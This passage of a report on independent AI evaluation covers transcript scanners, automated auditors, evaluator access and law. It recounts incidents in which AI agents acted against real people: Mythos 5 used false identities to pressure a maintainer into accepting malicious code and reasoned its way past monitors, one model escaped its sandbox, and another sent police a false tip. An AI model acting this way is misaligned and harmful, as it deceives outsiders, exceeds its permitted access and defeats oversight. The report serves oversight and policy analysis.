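The two newest models rarely gave up, so part of the apparent progress since early 2024 may be that newer models work better with the test. The size of this effect is unknown because AISI ran some of its checks on only a few tasks and didn't establish which faults a better prompt would have fixed.

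### Tools for reading transcripts

Nobody can read thousands of transcripts of this length, so AISI and the software group Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, which searches them with "scanners". A scanner looks for one thing, such as refusals, signs that the model knows it is being tested, or calls to tools that don't exist. It can be either a phrase search or a question about the transcript put to a language model.

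A scanner can be wrong. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out a seven-step method in which people read some transcripts before they design a scanner, then check a sample of its results by hand. For a subjective question, such as whether an answer was harmful, several people may need to label the sample. CAISI, the US testing centre, also uses AI tools to find cheating and other measurement problems in its evaluations, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

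Scout is most useful for counting something across many transcripts. AISI has since released Transect, which helps an evaluator follow what an agent did, decide which parts to investigate and check an interpretation against the original text.

### Automated auditors

Anthropic has released two open-source tools that automate more of the work in behaviour tests. With Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the output of any tools while interacting with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 such descriptions. Bloom, released two months later, takes a single behaviour, such as flattery, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often it appears.

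To validate Bloom, Anthropic compared ordinary Claude models with versions it had deliberately given one of ten quirks. Bloom's scores separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. Staff also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean the same order. These results are good enough for a first screen, but a deliberate quirk is probably easier to find than one that training produced by accident.

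Tests with invented tools are safe because a dangerous command has no effect. Cyber evaluators need to know whether an attack works, so they can't rely on these tests as much. They give the model real software and sometimes a real network.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

The 19 unsanctioned actions that led AISI to build its supply-chain simulation occurred during a routine comparison of two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models. AISI had turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off so that the test would measure the models' full ability.

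In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

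The figures are a poor estimate of how often either model would do this. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because agents in later runs found and used material that an earlier agent had left online for them.

AISI identified several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet against real targets, because AISI had thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions.

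The sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. A sandbox protects the evaluator's computers, and limits on network access protect other people's. AISI had deliberately left the network open. It had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and had not reassessed it quickly enough. Its Playbook, published five weeks earlier, recommends matching containment to the risk of the work.

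AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the first actions had taken place three days earlier. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

AISI said it would add such monitoring, limit network access more precisely and check that tasks can be solved in the intended way. It has also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

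### Why Mythos 5 carried on

On 23 October, AISI reported experiments on the model's reasoning. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institide finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) explains that AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the earlier run, then either let it continue or asked whether the attack would be harmful. The model often agreed that the attack would be harmful and attacked anyway. It attacked just as often when AISI edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

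Mythos 5 justified this by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one, so AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The finding is worrying, although the targets in the replays were presumably not real, so a model that suspected a simulation may have been right. But that doesn't explain why it would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out.

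Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The replays started from a situation that had already led to an attack once, so the 83 per cent is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The comparison is more informative because it suggests that the situation alone doesn't make every model attack.

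False justifications also make monitoring harder. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's reasoning made the actions look legitimate. Both statements can be true if its other monitors rely more on a model's actions than on its written reasoning.

### Other tests that reached the real world

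In the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw to complete its task, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Модель Mythos від Anthropic створювала фейкові особистості для обману людей*.

Anthropic describes four incidents in which the isolation was missing without anyone realising, all in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Evaluators can't ignore rare behaviour at this scale, since something that happens once in a million runs would happen about nine times in 9.2 million.

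TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. Its author, who co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, puts the true number of incidents above 80.

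Even a complete log offers no protection until someone reads it, and some of these incidents went unnoticed for a long time. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip on 18 July, and nobody found out for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

### The ten US practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. They use the term "super intelligence" (SI), which an executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov explains. The National Law Review (2026) groups the practices by stage:

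| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Minimal access, a short list of permitted network addresses, drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits, logs that agents can't alter |
| Respond | 5. Keeping evidence; 6. Stopping the activity | Saved model weights, automatic shutdown, a pause for similar agents |
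| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims |

The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures. Because the definition includes implicit policies, AISI's incident would count even though AISI had never explicitly forbidden its agents to deceive real people.

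"Uninstructed" excludes anything the agent did because its operator or an adversary told it to, such as following hidden instructions an attacker planted on a web page. The definition is harder to apply when one agent acts on suggestions left by another, as happened at AISI, because it is unclear whether the agent that left them counts as an adversary.

For incidents during training only, the agencies recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original misbehaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer simply penalises whatever the monitor caught, the model may learn to evade the monitor.

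The TechRadar article objects that the practices are written for organisations that run the tests, although none of the outside victims was testing an agent when it was hit. It also notes that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access keys that agents use to act on other people's systems. These gaps matter to potential victims, but the document is meant to stop incidents at their source, where one laboratory's precautions can protect many outsiders. NIST plans further guidance on incidents with autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

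### Realism and containment

Evaluators have good reasons to make tests realistic. AISI, for example, had opened the network to avoid under-elicitation, since a model that can't download a common tool may fail a task for that reason alone.

Evaluators can provide the tools without giving the agent access to the whole internet. The US practices recommend a strict list of permitted addresses, reached through a gateway that the operator monitors. An agent could then download software from an approved copy but not send messages to outsiders. Whoever writes the list has to predict which tools the agent will need, and may leave out one that would have led to an unexpected success. That seems an acceptable drawback, especially as staff can read the transcript, see which requests the gateway refused and extend the list.

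Testing is harder when the ability itself involves affecting outsiders, such as deceiving a project's maintainer. An evaluator can't let a model try this on people who haven't agreed to it, so the people and their project have to be simulated, as they were in AISI's test of Astra. The model may notice that they are artificial and behave differently. The evaluator can honestly tell the model that everything is simulated if the network really is closed. At Anthropic the network wasn't closed, so the models had been given a false reason to think that their actions were harmless.

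Closed environments can also leak information. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the organisation running it, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed part of the history of AISI's research. AISI has also built SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. Such a test needs a second barrier around the sandbox the agent is trying to escape.

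Evaluators may want to use AI agents to look for holes in their containment, since agents are good at this. The agencies recommend it only where an agent that goes out of scope couldn't harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA. They also advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access, which it had previously allowed by default in its cyber ranges.

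## Who checks the developers' results?

Developers test and judge their own models, and they profit from releasing them. This can bias even an honest company's results. Suppose a model is right at a threshold and its developer has four reasonable ways to test it, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of putting the model below the threshold. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. Staff who already believe the model is safe may easily decide that a test that put it below the threshold was the best one.

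An outside evaluator doesn't profit from the release and may choose a different method. It can also compare companies, and government evaluators may know about threats that developers don't. But outsiders need to show their evidence too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against relying on faith in institutions when verifiable evidence could be available.

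### The main testing bodies

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and focuses on national security, including cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Specialists from across the US government can join its tests, some of which may take place in classified settings.

Government evaluators are financially independent of developers but depend on politicians. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that the US centre still had no permanent legal basis. One director had lost the job after four days, and White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

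METR tests developers' models and reviews the developers' own risk reports. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access and tokens. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Losing a developer's goodwill would therefore not threaten METR's finances, but METR would lose access to that developer's unreleased models.

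### What access lets evaluators find

An evaluator with only a few days before a release can run automatic benchmarks but not weeks of expert red-teaming. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research initially had two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack and ended up with six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

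Early access can also help with tests after release. The US centre studied ChatGPT Agent before its launch, which helped the team understand how the product worked. According to OpenAI, the team later found the two security flaws described earlier and built a working attack by combining them with a way of hijacking the agent.

An evaluator who has only the public version of a model can test its safeguards but may learn little about the abilities behind them. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI model versions with some protections removed, along with internal policy documents and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to retrain models and change its software and how it enforced its policies.

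An outside evaluator's judgement may still depend on what the developer says. METR based its finding of low risk for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on its own tests, the model's reasoning traces, and OpenAI's statements about training and expected abilities. Its judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores.

Reviewers can question a developer's conclusions more effectively if they see the evidence behind them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it saw five passages omitted from the public version, as well as a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

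Other weaknesses are visible only from inside the company. In separate three-week exercises, METR staff tried to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A Redwood employee helped with the OpenAI exercise. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Testing the models alone would have revealed little about whether the companies could catch a misbehaving model.

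### Access without the right to publish

Good access helps the public only if the evaluator can report what it found. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR had more freedom in a wider study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company shared its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make these deployments very hard to stop.

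The companies could not veto that report, but they could redact their own information or leave the project silently. If a company with poor results left, readers might never know that it had taken part. METR admits that its need for good relationships affected its decisions. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main findings. Those decisions may have been reasonable, but readers cannot check them.

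### American and British access in 2026

In May 2026, the US centre, then called CAISI, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

The agreements were voluntary. At the time, the Trump administration was reportedly considering compulsory review before release, but an executive order on 2 June called only for a voluntary framework for cyber tests. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Without the text, outsiders couldn't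 tell what the tests covered or what would happen after a bad result.

British access became less certain in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although US bodies had access. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month, so either the policy had exceptions or officials hadn't applied it consistently.

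In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. He did not list all the models, so it is unclear from his statement whether AISI had regained early access to every one.

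### National control or shared access?

The US government has a reasonable argument for testing first. A model without safeguards could help an attacker, and every organisation that receives a copy is another place someone could steal it from. Attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

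AISI argues that no country can deal with these risks alone. People outside the US will use the models and may be attacked with them. A second team may also find problems the first missed. If two teams independently find 60 per cent of the serious flaws each, together they find 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²). The gain is smaller if both use the same methods.

A short, fixed period for US testing would meet the security concern better than an open-ended delay, because AISI could still test before release. Sharing only the US results would help less, since AISI couldn't try its own methods or check how the US testers reached their conclusions.

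### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge.

Anthropic and OpenAI then negotiated over what evaluators could say. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic says the description does not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI says it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

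Later that month, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR has the most access, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

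OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. They include Transluce and Goodfire, research labs that study models' behavior and internal workings.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
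| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
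| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined; mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to the original pledge. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

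OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of employee-level access. Zvi points out that evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI describes the arrangements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its offer of source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them. This access could still lead to important findings, though mostly on questions OpenAI has agreed to in advance.

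The publication terms matter as much as the access. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a month, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim and explain how that limits its conclusions. It can also refuse redactions that OpenAI wants only because a finding is unfavourable.

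Companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. This is a sensible rule, because a consultancy that wrote a damaging report could lose that other business as well as its evaluation contract.

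### What the law requires

The EU goes furthest in requiring developers to test their systems, while California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls SB 53 the first US law on frontier developers.

| Rule | Date | Testing and reporting | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office can evaluate models or appoint independent experts |
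| EU Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025 | A voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories use independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and where no qualified evaluator is available |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and report critical incidents | They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but need not use any |
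| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Oversight by a new state office |

Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure on frontier AI.

SB 53 can reveal that a company did no outside testing, but it doesn't require the company to do any. The EU Code comes closer to requiring it, although a developer could try to rely on the Code's exceptions, and some companies have not signed it. In their White House accord of September 2026, companies also promised to use outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary.

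States can use older laws too. On the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair business practices by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. If the suit succeeds, it could give developers a strong reason to contain their tests. Unlike a lawsuit, though, a testing rule can apply before any harm occurs.

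### Why evaluators want common standards

Even two independent evaluators may disagree because they ran the same test differently. In November 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes compared their tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model. The tests covered academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages, and the institutes found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. In 2025, members of their international network ran a larger exercise on agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber security.

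Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task in a cyber test on any one attempt. One institute allows a single attempt per task and reports 30 per cent. Another allows three and counts any success, so it reports 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If both use a warning level of 50 per cent, only the second raises an alarm, although they tested the same model on the same tasks.

Common standards would make such results comparable and leave developers less room to choose a convenient method. OpenAI contributes recommendations for these standards in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Developers have useful experience, but they shouldn't have the final say on standards others will use to judge them.

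It seems better to standardise what evaluators report than the tests themselves, because benchmarks saturate and developers may train models to do well on a test they know is coming. The required details could include the version tested, the safeguards removed, the number of attempts, the token budget and any limits on access. Evaluators could then try new methods without making their results impossible to compare.

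### Voluntary or compulsory testing?

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to what evaluators have already learned from it. METR has seen unreleased models, raw reasoning and internal incident reports, and thinks it useful to try new arrangements without the friction of formal oversight. A law written in 2024 might have required chatbot tests that would now reveal little about agents. Companies may also be more open with evaluators who can't punish them.

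Voluntary access for outside evaluators is weakest when the public needs it most, because a company with something to hide can refuse, limit what is tested or choose a friendlier evaluator. Careful companies also take on burdens that their competitors avoid. These are strong reasons to make outside testing compulsory for the most capable models.

Governments can misuse power over releases or use it unpredictably. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* claims that the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 switched off in June and later allowed its release (mattsbiodefense, 2026). If so, officials already had more influence over releases than the word "voluntary" implies. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain officials as well as companies.

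The law could require access without prescribing the tests. Large developers would have to give qualified evaluators enough time, versions of the model without safeguards and the relevant internal records, and could redact only for narrow reasons. Evaluators would choose their methods and publish their conclusions. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluators, or at least approve them, and few organisations yet have the necessary skills.
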